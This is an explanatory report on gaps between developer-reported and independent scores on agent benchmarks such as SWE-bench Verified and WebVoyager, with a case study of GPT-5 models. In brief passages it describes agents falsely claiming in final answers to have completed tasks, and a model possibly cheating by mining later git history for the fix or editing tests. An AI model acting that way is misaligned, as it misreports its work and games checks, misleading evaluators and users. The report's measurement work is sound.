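# Gaps between developer-reported and independently obtained scores on agent benchmarks

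## What an agent benchmark score depends on

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files or operate a web browser, see the result, and act again. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for such systems and a method for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The score is usually the share of tasks solved. When companies release a model, they publish developer-reported scores, which come from the organisation that built the model or agent. Independent scores come from parties that did not build it, such as Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks. These parties test the same models and often get a different score.

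Developer-reported and independently obtained scores can differ without anyone having made a mistake. A score depends on more than the model, and two parties who report the same model and benchmark names may have run quite different evaluations. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on one coding benchmark differ by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which score to cite.

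### A coding task and a web task

That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task began as an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, which a programmer later resolved by changing the code and adding tests. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the function `kernS` in the algebra library SymPy stops with an error when it receives the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`.

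The agent gets the issue and the project's code, but not the tests. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It sends the issue to the model, which replies with a command, such as a search for `kernS`. The scaffold runs the command and sends back the output, and this repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. The harness is the program that sets up each task, runs the agent, and collects and scores the result. To score this task, it runs two groups of hidden tests on the edited code. Tests in the first group failed before the original repair and must now pass; here they check that `kernS` returns the right expression. The second group contains tests that passed both before and after the original repair, and they must still pass to show that the agent's edit hasn't broken the behavior they cover. If any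 required test fails, the task counts as unsolved.

These tests are the grader, the part of the system that decides success, and they can be unfair. One scikit-learn issue reported that a function ignored one of its arguments. The hidden test passed only if the code gave a warning in the exact words that the programmers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers reviewing each task. It discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

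Tasks on live websites have no such tests. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) collected 643 tasks on 15 public sites. One task asks the agent to find the nearest shop to a given postcode where an iPad cover is available for pickup. The agent sees screenshots with numbered buttons and links, and it clicks, types and scrolls for at most 15 steps. In the paper's run it answered "Apple Tower Theatre". The correct answer might be a different shop on another day, and only 22.3% of the tasks have an answer that the team considered stable even in the short term. People therefore read the rollout, the full record of one attempt, and judged whether it succeeded. GPT-4V also judged the attempts, using the final answer and the last few screenshots, and it agreed with the people 85.3% of the time.

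*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) later found comparatively low agreement between that automatic judge and human verdicts, chiefly because agents claimed in their final answers to have found or done things they had not, and the judge accepted those claims. Anthropic's engineering guide to evaluations gives the example of a flight-booking agent, whose closing message may say the flight is booked, while the actual outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An evaluator usually cannot check the database behind a live website that someone else runs.

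### What has to be fixed before a score means anything

An agent's score depends on which version of the model was run and how it was accessed. Providers can switch a model name to a newer version without notice, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the run as well as the name. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface (API). Models with publicly downloadable weights are even harder to identify precisely, because several companies host them. When Epoch AI ran such models through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short or allowed less output than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how long OpenAI's open model gpt-oss should reason never properly reached the host, so all three levels performed alike. Epoch AI saw most of these problems on a multiple-choice science test. An agent calls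 the model many times in a run, so such faults have more chances to affect its score.

An agent's score also depends on the scaffold. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the open model Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks in two scaffolds, and it averaged 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. A report may need to give the scaffold's version as well as its name. The official SWE-bench leaderboard includes a comparison of models that all run in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Its maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable, because models issue commands differently in version 2. Version 2 also no longer sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Temperature alone can change a score considerably. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature to zero for another model, DeepSWE-preview,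 its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Limits on steps, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and time also affect scores, since a model that needs 20 steps to complete a task will fail if it is allowed only 15.

The meaning of a score depends on how many attempts the agent gets at each task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved with one attempt each, often averaged over several runs. Pass@k is the share solved in at least one of *k* attempts. Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2% in the same scaffold, and both figures are valid. A developer may also use best-of-k selection, in which the agent makes several attempts and a selection rule picks one to submit without using the grader's results. The resulting score cannot exceed pass@k over the same attempts, but it can be well above pass@1.

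Both parties must also have run the same subset of the benchmark's tasks, which forms the score's denominator. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. The environment image, a packaged copy of the operating system, libraries and project files in which the agent works, needs an exact fingerprint, because the owner of a label such as "latest" can later attach it to different contents.

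The grader also needs a version number, because changing how it scores runs can change the result. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) rescored stored outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the scoring rule, and results moved by as much as 20.9 points. Part of the scoring rule is how to count runs that crash. Suppose an agent solves 375 of 500 tasks and another 20 attempts crash because a server stopped responding. If the evaluator counts the crashes as failures, the score is 75%. If the evaluator drops them, it is 375 out of 480, or 78.1%. If the evaluator reruns them, it could be anywhere from 75% to 79%. Readers can seldom tell which of these happened, because none of the 50 evaluation and training repositories that Masters and colleagues audited shows the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score.

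### Three things called reproduction

People use "reproduction" for at least three exercises, and a good deal of confusion about benchmark gaps comes from treating them as one.

A same-settings rerun repeats the developer's run without changing anything on the list above. If the developer reported 75% and careful reruns keep giving 65%, either the reported number is wrong or the developer didn't disclose something that affected the score. This is the only one of the three exercises that can show an error in a reported score, though someone who reads the original rollouts may also find one. It is also the rarest, because the developer must have disclosed the settings and the outsider must have access to the same tools.

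A changed-setup rerun keeps the tasks but alters something else, most often the scaffold, and often deliberately. Epoch AI explains that an evaluator who wants to compare models should put them all in one standardised scaffold, whereas one who wants to know the most a model can do should use the best product built around it. A developer's 75% and an outsider's 68% can therefore both be correct, because they can measure different things. In 2024, OpenAI was the outsider when it tested other people's scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. It used default settings where it lacked the documented ones, and warned that its results might differ from those on the official leaderboard. A gap from a changed-setup rerun measures the combined effect of everything that changed, so attributing it to one cause requires changing one thing at a time.

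A revised-task test replaces or rewrites some of a benchmark's tasks. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) removed WebVoyager tasks that barely required a browser, added harder ones, and specified the website for each task. The new set has 535 tasks instead of 643. When they ran OpenAI's Operator agent on it, the agent scored lower than OpenAI had reported for the old set. This result is informative about Operator, and perhaps about how easy the old tasks were, but it cannot show that OpenAI miscounted.

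The causes of a score gap can be hard to separate in practice. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) reports scores on an offline version of WebVoyager, again with 643 tasks, for five models whose developers had published results from the live sites. All five scored lower than their developers had reported, by 12.8 to 33.1 points. But the new version both replaced the live web with a fixed environment and made the grader stricter, by checking which pages the agent visited and whether a database had changed, so the drop has at least two possible causes. Rerunning the test under exactly the same settings is nearly impossible on the live web. Akkil and colleagues found that more than 75 of the original WebVoyager tasks contain fixed calendar dates that have since passed, and evaluators have moved them forward in different ways. Sites also show different pages in different countries, and some now block visitors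 that look like software.

### How much of a gap can be luck

Even a rerun with the same settings will not return exactly the same score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited number of similar tasks would give. For pass-or-fail results, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. It is about 1.9 points for a score of 75% on 500 tasks and about 6.5 points for a score of 70% on 50 tasks. A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 71% to 79% for the first score and from about 57% to 83% for the second.

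The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a large pool. SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from 12 projects, and an agent that solves one task from a project may be more likely to solve others from the same project. Miller's correction for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than 1.9 points when the score is used to measure coding ability in general.

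When two parties dispute a reported score, the error bars given by the formula are more likely to be too large than too small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of random variation that the formula combines, which are the selection of tasks for the benchmark and the model's output on each task. When a developer and an outsider run the same 500 tasks, the selection of tasks doesn't contribute to the difference between their scores.

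The two runs should be compared task by task, because totals alone can make a real difference look like chance. Suppose, in an invented example, that the developer's run solves 375 of 500 tasks and the outsider's solves 355, a gap of 4 points. An analyst who has only the totals must treat the runs as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 2.8 points, and the gap could easily be chance. Now suppose the task lists show that both runs solved the same 335 tasks and failed the same 105, while the developer's run alone solved 40 and the outsider's alone solved 20. The gap comes entirely from the 60 tasks with different results, which split two to one in the developer's favor. The standard error of the paired difference is about 1.5 points, so the gap is 2.6 standard errors, which would be unlikely to arise by chance.

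The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance is larger when the two runs agree more on which tasks are easy, so pairing then reduces the standard error more. Had the runs disagreed on 160 tasks, split 90 to 70, the same 4-point gap would have had a standard error of 2.5 points and been weak evidence of a real difference. Across pairs of systems on SWE-bench Verified, Wang finds that the paired standard error is close to that of a single score. At a score of 75%, that is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 from the unpaired formula. Two runs of one model should usually agree more than two different models do. Pairing requires both parties' results for every task, but many developers publish only the total.

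Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, running each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks. Within a single configuration, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half of what the simple formula gives. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model produce the same output every time, did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that serve the model introduce small numerical differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote 93 identical tokens and then chose a different phrase. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

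The typical standard deviation in these tests was 1.5 points. At that level, two single runs with identical settings would differ by no more than about 4 points 95% of the time, so a 3-point gap between one developer run and one outside run is no evidence of an error, but a 10-point gap is very hard to attribute to chance. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise slowly. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs on each side, and a difference of 1 point takes 36. The best model they tested scored only about 64%, and stronger models may well vary less.

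### Why contamination is a separate problem

SWE-bench's issues and their fixes are on public web pages, and language models are trained on text from the web, so a model may have been trained on the solution to a task before being tested on it. OpenAI warned of this problem, called training-data contamination, when it released SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is a serious reason to doubt that a high score shows skill at fixing unfamiliar bugs.

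Contamination is a poor explanation for a gap between two parties' scores, because both parties test the same weights, which contain whatever the model memorised. If memorisation adds 10 points to the developer's score, it should add about 10 to the outsider's. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi write, "Contamination explains levels; under-specification explains spread." In a revised-task test, however, the model may never have seen the new tasks, so memorisation raises only the score on the original ones. Epoch AI also points out that an agent with access to a search engine may find the published answer during the run. This is a leak in the environment, and it can raise one party's score alone if the other has blocked the relevant sites.

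## GPT-5 models on SWE-bench Verified: OpenAI's scores and Epoch AI's

OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025 and published a SWE-bench Verified score for each. Epoch AI ran the same models and got scores roughly six to nine points lower. These were changed-setup reruns, since Epoch AI runs every model in Epoch's own scaffold, so the lower scores do not show that OpenAI's were wrong. The change of scaffold could explain some or all of the gap.

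### The scores side by side

OpenAI first reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), leaving out 23 tasks that did not run reliably on its machines. Three months later, in *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), it reported 72.8% for GPT-5 and 76.3% for GPT-5.1, both on all 500 tasks. Both models ran at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it acts. The scaffold, which OpenAI calls a harness, included apply_patch, a tool that lets the model edit files by listing the lines to remove and add. OpenAI reported 80.0% for GPT-5.2 in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), using a new and higher effort setting, xhigh, but did not describe the scaffold.

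Epoch AI's scores for the two later models, 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2, come secondhand from gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, a blog post that cites a thread by Epoch AI on X. The post is about Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade to its setup, and the scores seem to date from after the upgrade. But gu-log doesn't give a version number or the reasoning effort for either score.

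The evidence for GPT-5 is less direct and comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked software maintainers to review code that models had written in Epoch AI's runs. The study covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and GPT-5 had passed the hidden tests on 61 of them (64%). METR found that pass rates on these 95 tasks were close to those on the whole benchmark, so GPT-5's full score in Epoch AI's scaffold was probably not far from 64%. The runs probably predate the February upgrade, because METR published less than four weeks after it and four maintainers first had to review 296 pieces of code.

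| Model | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.8% (500 tasks) | about 64% (95 tasks, from METR) | about 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% (500 tasks) | 68% (from gu-log) | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 74% (from gu-log) | 6.0 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps on the two later models. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between single runs. If these models vary by that much, two runs with identical settings would differ by 6 points or more about once in 200 comparisons, and by 8 points far less often. The GPT-5 estimate is much weaker evidence because it covers only 95 tasks, and its 95% interval, about 55% to 74%, includes OpenAI's figure. It is somewhat informative only because METR found the sample representative.

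### How Epoch AI runs a task

According to Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page, each task starts in a Docker container, an isolated and minimal Linux system that holds the project's code and the libraries it needs. The container has no network access, so the agent cannot look up the published fix.

The fix may also be inside the container. A copy of a project normally includes its full history in git, the tool programmers use to record changes, and that history includes changes made after the issue. Resetting the files to an earlier date does not erase these later entries. In a post about its container images for the benchmark, Epoch AI warned that a model trying to cheat might find the entries through the label of a later version, or by searching for entries that nothing points to any more. It thought this unlikely with the models of the time. Its current setup deletes all history from after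 the issue.

The model then receives a fairly simple prompt containing the issue, the repository (the project's code), the available tools, the token budget, and an instruction not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match. Even if the repair were sound, the hidden tests would call the function by its old name and fail.

From here the scaffold is a plain loop. On each turn the model reasons, takes a single action and sees the output, along with a reminder of how many tokens it has left. It has three tools:

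- a bash tool, which runs commands in the container;
- a text editor in the format that Anthropic uses for its models;
- an apply_patch tool in the format that OpenAI uses.

Epoch AI offers both editing formats because they belong to the two leading coding APIs and other developers often adopt them. GPT-5.1 therefore had the same general kind of editing tool in Epoch AI's run as in OpenAI's.

The loop ends when the model submits its work or exceeds a token limit. A language model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation on every turn. Providers can cache the part they have already processed, which makes it cheaper to reread. Epoch AI allows 20 million cached tokens per task and 2 million uncached tokens, which include the model's output and reasoning. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its code as it stands. Epoch AI says models have reached these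 limits only when something went badly wrong, such as a model getting stuck repeating itself. The limits are therefore unlikely to cause any gap that remains under the current setup.

Finally, the harness runs the hidden tests on the edited code. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It expects leaving them out to make a negligible difference.

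### The upgrade of February 2026

Epoch AI introduced this setup on 12 February 2026 as version 2.0.0. The organization changed the scaffold, environments and token limits at the same time, reran key models, and reported that performance improved significantly. Because the models' weights had not changed, some of the gap between Epoch AI's earlier scores and the developers' must have come from Epoch AI's earlier setup.

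*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI by Brand and Denain (2025), describes the earlier setup. It ran on Inspect, an evaluation framework, with tools from SWE-agent, a scaffold that Brand and Denain describe as having a special file viewer and an editor that checks code for errors. Some models often failed to call these tools correctly, and the attempt then counted as a failure, so a model could fail a task before it reached the bug. The most extreme case was DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools. DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold, Agentless. Failed tool calls may not explain the whole 24.6-point gap, but a model that cannot use its tools will look much worse at fixing software than it is.

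The old token limit may have been just as important. In the container-image post, Epoch AI gave each attempt 300,000 tokens and counted the input and output of every call, so text repeated from earlier in the conversation was counted again each time. If every turn adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, the *k*-th call involves about 5,000*k* tokens, and the total after *n* turns is 5,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The total is 275,000 after ten turns and 330,000 after eleven, so the agent runs out on its eleventh turn. Under the current rules, most of the repeated text counts toward the 20 million cached tokens, and the same agent could continue for about 90 turns.

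Real runs came close to the old cap. Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet under it and reported that a full evaluation used 100 to 150 million tokens. That averages 200,000 to 300,000 tokens for each of the 500 tasks, so many attempts probably ended because the agent ran out of tokens. Epoch AI does not say whether the cap was still in place when it first ran GPT-5. If it was, the limit would have put a model that takes many turns to check its own work at a greater disadvantage than most.

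Scores for the same GPT-5 model from before and after the upgrade would be the best measure of how much the evaluator's setup contributed, but they aren't available. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't give the sizes of the improvements, and gu-log reports only that many scores jumped. METR's figure for GPT-5 is probably from before the upgrade, and the scores in gu-log are for different models, so any difference between them would reflect both better models and a better setup. The 8-point gap for GPT-5.1 is also hard to interpret because the 68% score has no version number. The gap remained after the upgrade if that score came from version 2, but some of it may already have closed if the score came from the old setup.

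### What other scaffolds do to the score

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. It does not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Starting from 65%, an increase of 11 points gives 76%, while a relative increase of 11% gives 72%. Points seem more likely, judging by Epoch AI's usage elsewhere. Brand and Denain wrote that a good scaffold can raise performance by up to 20%, and one of their examples was GPT-4o, which rose from 23% to 33.2% with a change of scaffold. That is a rise of about 10 points, but a relative increase of 44%, which is far above their stated maximum.

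A more serious problem with using the 11% to explain the gap is that Epoch AI does not name the scaffolds it compared. If one of them was OpenAI's own, the 11 points may just be the difference between a score of about 64% in Epoch AI's scaffold and the 74.9% that OpenAI first reported. The explanation would then be circular, because the 11% would be the same gap it is meant to explain.

Scores for GPT-5 from third parties avoid this problem. The SWE-bench team's bash-only comparison uses mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model the issue and a bash shell, runs it in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and provides no special editing tools. The team says it makes only general fixes and clarifications to the prompt and does not adjust the setup to raise scores. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new round of these runs because the laboratories had not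 reported the results themselves. Wizwand's *Software Engineering Issue Resolution on SWE-bench 500 (test)*, a page on a site that gathers benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 65.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 71.8% in OpenHands, another coding agent. Vals AI, an evaluation company, got 68.8% with a standardised scaffold that gave the model a suite of tools.

With OpenHands, GPT-5 scored within a point of the 72.8% that OpenAI reported on all 500 tasks. Its score with mini-SWE-agent was 7.8 points below OpenAI's, and switching to OpenHands recovered 6.8 of those points. It is therefore quite plausible that the scaffold alone could produce most of the gap, even if OpenAI had nothing that outsiders lacked. This is not a controlled experiment, though, because Wizwand collects results from different places, and the two runs may also have differed in reasoning effort or in the number of attempts per task.

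The bash-only runs are also a check on Epoch AI's results. GPT-5 scored 65.0% in mini-SWE-agent and about 64% in Epoch AI's scaffold, and Wizwand lists GPT-5.2 at 71.8% in mini-SWE-agent, against Epoch AI's 74%. Differences of 1 or 2 points are well within the noise. Two separately maintained setups therefore produced similar scores, both lower than OpenAI's, which makes it less likely that a bug peculiar to Epoch AI caused its low scores. Similarities between the setups weaken this evidence. Epoch AI based its current prompt closely on the one in the bash-only runs, and both scaffolds are plain loops, so they may lower a model's score in the same way.

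The size of the effect also varies a great deal from model to model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists scores for several models in the same three scaffolds:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Largest difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% | 7.6 |
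| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% | 0.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses more than 7 points in mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Opus 4.5 loses almost nothing. Epoch AI suggests that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. The two Claude models fit that pattern, but Qwen3-Coder-Next does not, since it has the lowest SWE-agent score in the table and varies the least. There is no standard way to convert a score from one scaffold to another, so GPT-5's 6.8-point difference between two scaffolds is only a rough guide to what GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 would gain.

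### Differences that are not the scaffold's tools

OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed thorough verification. OpenAI says the same prompt did not help its earlier model o3, which implies that it did help GPT-5, though OpenAI does not say by how much. Epoch AI does not describe any similar instruction in its own prompt. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 scored about the same whether it called tools in plain text or in JSON, a data format in which a misplaced quotation mark can make a call invalid. The format of tool calls is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, at least for GPT-5 in a scaffold that OpenAI built for it.

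The interface an evaluator uses to access the model could account for another few points. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, can raise scores by up to 3%, but none of OpenAI's three announcements gives this figure. If it means 3 percentage points and the full gain applied, it would explain a little over a third of the gap for GPT-5.1. Epoch AI does not say which interface it used for that model, and if it also used the Responses API, the interface would explain none of the gap.

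Reasoning effort could matter more. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning through the API unless the user requests it, so an evaluator who overlooked the setting would test a much weaker model, though nothing suggests that Epoch AI did so. If Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 at high effort while OpenAI used xhigh, however, that difference would explain part of the 6-point gap. OpenAI also says it ran its GPT-5.2 benchmarks in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from that of public ChatGPT.

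Epoch AI also blocks network access and deletes later git history, and OpenAI does not say in the three announcements whether it did the same. Without these precautions, an agent might find the human solution and score higher without being any better at repairing software. There is no evidence that this happened in OpenAI's runs, but ruling it out would require examining the rollouts.

Results on GPQA-Diamond, a simpler benchmark, are a good reason to look for the cause of the SWE-bench Verified gap in the agent setup. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions, which the model answers with no tools and no loop, so there is hardly any scaffold to vary. Epoch AI says that AI developers' scores on this benchmark match those from independent runs. If OpenAI routinely inflated its results, or if its API served outsiders a distinctly worse model, the scores should differ there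 too.

The matching GPQA-Diamond scores do not rule out small differences in the model itself. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the standard error at OpenAI's reported 85.7% for GPT-5 is about 2.5 points. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open-weight model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the spread was not statistically significant. A slight fault in how a provider serves a model could therefore go unnoticed on GPQA-Diamond and still lower the score on a coding benchmark by several points.

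### One scaffold for every model, or the best one for each

OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5 is a small example of a general disagreement over whether to customise the setup for each model. A developer knows how its model tends to behave and can write instructions that suit it. Epoch AI objects that customising the setup risks hill-climbing, which means repeatedly adjusting it and keeping whatever raises the score. Customisation also makes models hard to compare, because a better score may reflect more work on the scaffold. Vals AI eventually gave every model only a bash tool for the same reason.

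Hill-climbing can inflate a score even when none of the adjustments improves performance. Suppose a developer tries ten equally effective prompts, runs each once, and publishes the best result. If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten will average about 2.3 points above the true score. A developer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on other tasks, or by rerunning the chosen setup and publishing only the new result. OpenAI does not say how it chose its prompt, so readers can't tell whether its score is inflated in this way.

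The argument against a standardised scaffold is that it partly measures how well a model works with tools it wasn't trained on. Brand and Denain observed that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, and that the gains don't always transfer to other scaffolds. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to do well in particular coding products, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and its own Codex. Programmers who use GPT-5 through those products benefit from that training, so a score from a simple agent loop may understate how well the model works for them.

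Using the same scaffold for every model also doesn't settle which model is better. In the Wizwand figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 5.4 points higher than Qwen3-Coder-Next when both use SWE-agent, but 2.7 points lower when both use mini-SWE-agent. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the difference between them by 8.1 points, about as much as the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5.1. A standardised scaffold removes the advantage of tuning, but it can still suit some models better than others.

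The standardised score is still the safer basis for ranking models from different companies, provided that the evaluator ensures every model can operate the tools. Epoch AI's earlier setup did not meet that condition for some models. The current one comes closer because it offers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's editing formats. OpenAI's 76.3% is more relevant to claims about what GPT-5.1 can achieve, though it would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the full scaffold and prompt for others to run.

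### What the scaffold does not yet explain

The evidence that the scaffold explains the gap is strongest for GPT-5, where OpenHands came within a point of OpenAI's 500-task figure. The scaffold is also the most likely main cause for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but no one has published the comparison that would establish it. gu-log states flatly that the GPT-5.1 gap is a scaffold problem and not a model problem, which goes further than its evidence because reasoning effort, the prompt, the choice of API and the environment may also have differed. No one has shown that OpenAI or Epoch AI made an error in these scores, although Epoch AI's upgrade is a tacit admission that its older scores were too low.

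Epoch AI has been able to run a better test since 13 February 2026, when it added Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to its setup as alternative scaffolds. Running GPT-5.1 in Codex on the same 484 tasks, with the same grader, reasoning effort and network restrictions as in Epoch AI's own loop, would change little besides the scaffold. If the score rose from 68% to about 76%, the scaffold would explain almost all of the gap. If it stayed near 68%, the next thing to examine would be whatever else OpenAI did differently and did not describe. OpenAI could settle the question more directly by releasing its task-by-task results and rollouts, but it has less reason to do so now because it stopped recommending the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), eleven days after Epoch AI's upgrade.

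## Omitted tasks and repeated attempts in SWE-bench Verified scores

A SWE-bench Verified score can also change when the model and scaffold stay the same. An evaluator may leave out tasks that don't work on its machines, or let the agent attempt each task several times and submit one of the results. OpenAI left out tasks in 2025, and Anthropic did both. Both companies disclosed this, usually in a footnote or an appendix. In these cases, omitting tasks can change the score by a few points at most, a limit anyone can calculate, while extra attempts can change it by considerably more.

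### Which tasks the evaluators left out

OpenAI left out 23 tasks and scored GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 on the remaining 477. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) lists the 23 tasks by name and explains that their solutions could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. For GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that the solutions did not reliably pass, which suggests that some passed on one run and failed on another. *Introducing GPT‑5* describes the 477 tasks as a fixed subset, so the omission does not affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models on that subset.

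When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it found 489 of the 500 tasks usable. On the other 11, the programmers' original fix failed the hidden tests on Anthropic's machines, so no model could have passed them. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks. Typical causes, according to its SWE-bench page, are tests that need network access and projects that don't work with their specified library versions. The page also says Anthropic fixed its problems and used all 500 tasks for later releases.

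Faults like these were one reason for creating SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later recalled that tests in the original SWE-bench could fail for no good reason, depending on the operating system or Python version. Human screening evidently did not remove the problem, since reviewers can't tell from reading an issue and its tests how the tests will run on other machines.

The published lists of omitted tasks are good evidence against the idea that the companies dropped tasks because their models found them hard. Only four tasks appear on both OpenAI's list and Anthropic's, so Anthropic could run 19 of the 23 tasks that OpenAI dropped, and OpenAI could run 7 of Anthropic's 11. Seven of OpenAI's 23 come from the plotting library Matplotlib, while five of Anthropic's 11 come from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. Trouble installing particular projects would produce clusters like these. Anthropic's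 test for a usable task also doesn't depend on the model, since it only checks whether the known solution passes.

### How far omitted tasks can move a score

If an evaluator runs *m* of a benchmark's *N* tasks and the agent solves a share *s* of those *m*, the agent has solved *sm* tasks. The agent could have solved anywhere from none to all of the other *N* − *m*, so its score on the full benchmark must lie between *sm*/*N* and (*sm* + *N* − *m*)/*N*.

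GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of 477 tasks, or about 260.4. Dividing by 500 gives 52.1%, a figure that OpenAI published itself as the conservative version of the score. If GPT-4.1 had solved all 23 missing tasks, the result would have been 56.7%. The same calculation works for other models:

| Model | Tasks run | Reported score | Full score if all omitted tasks fail | Full score if all omitted tasks pass |
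|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 63.7% | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| o3 | 477 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

The distance between the two bounds depends only on how many tasks are missing. It is 4.6 points for 23 tasks, 3.2 for 16 and 2.2 for 11. The most a reported score can overstate the full one is *s*(*N* − *m*)/*N*, which also depends on the score. That is 2.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 3.4 points for GPT-5.

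OpenAI later reported 72.8% for GPT-5 on all 500 tasks, which is within the bounds. If GPT-5 did equally well on the original 477 both times, it solved about 7 of the 23 tasks that OpenAI had left out, or roughly 30%, which would make them much harder for it than the rest. This estimate is rough because a one-point difference between the two evaluations would change it by about five tasks, and some of the 2.1-point drop could be noise.

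Epoch AI checked the effect of its own omissions more directly, using the SWE-bench team's run of GPT-5 Mini on all 500 tasks in its bash-only comparison. Removing Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks from those results changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. GPT-5 Mini must have solved about 10 of the 16, nearly the same proportion as of the other tasks. Epoch AI calculates that its exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only for a model that solved every included task and none of the excluded ones. For a model with GPT-5 Mini's score, the exclusions could inflate the result by at most 1.9 points.

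This check covers one model of middling strength, but Epoch AI also found that earlier bash-only runs had collectively solved 11 of the 16 omitted tasks. A model that solved 97% of the 484 tasks and only those 11 of the omitted ones would score 96.1% on the full set, 0.9 points lower than on the 484.

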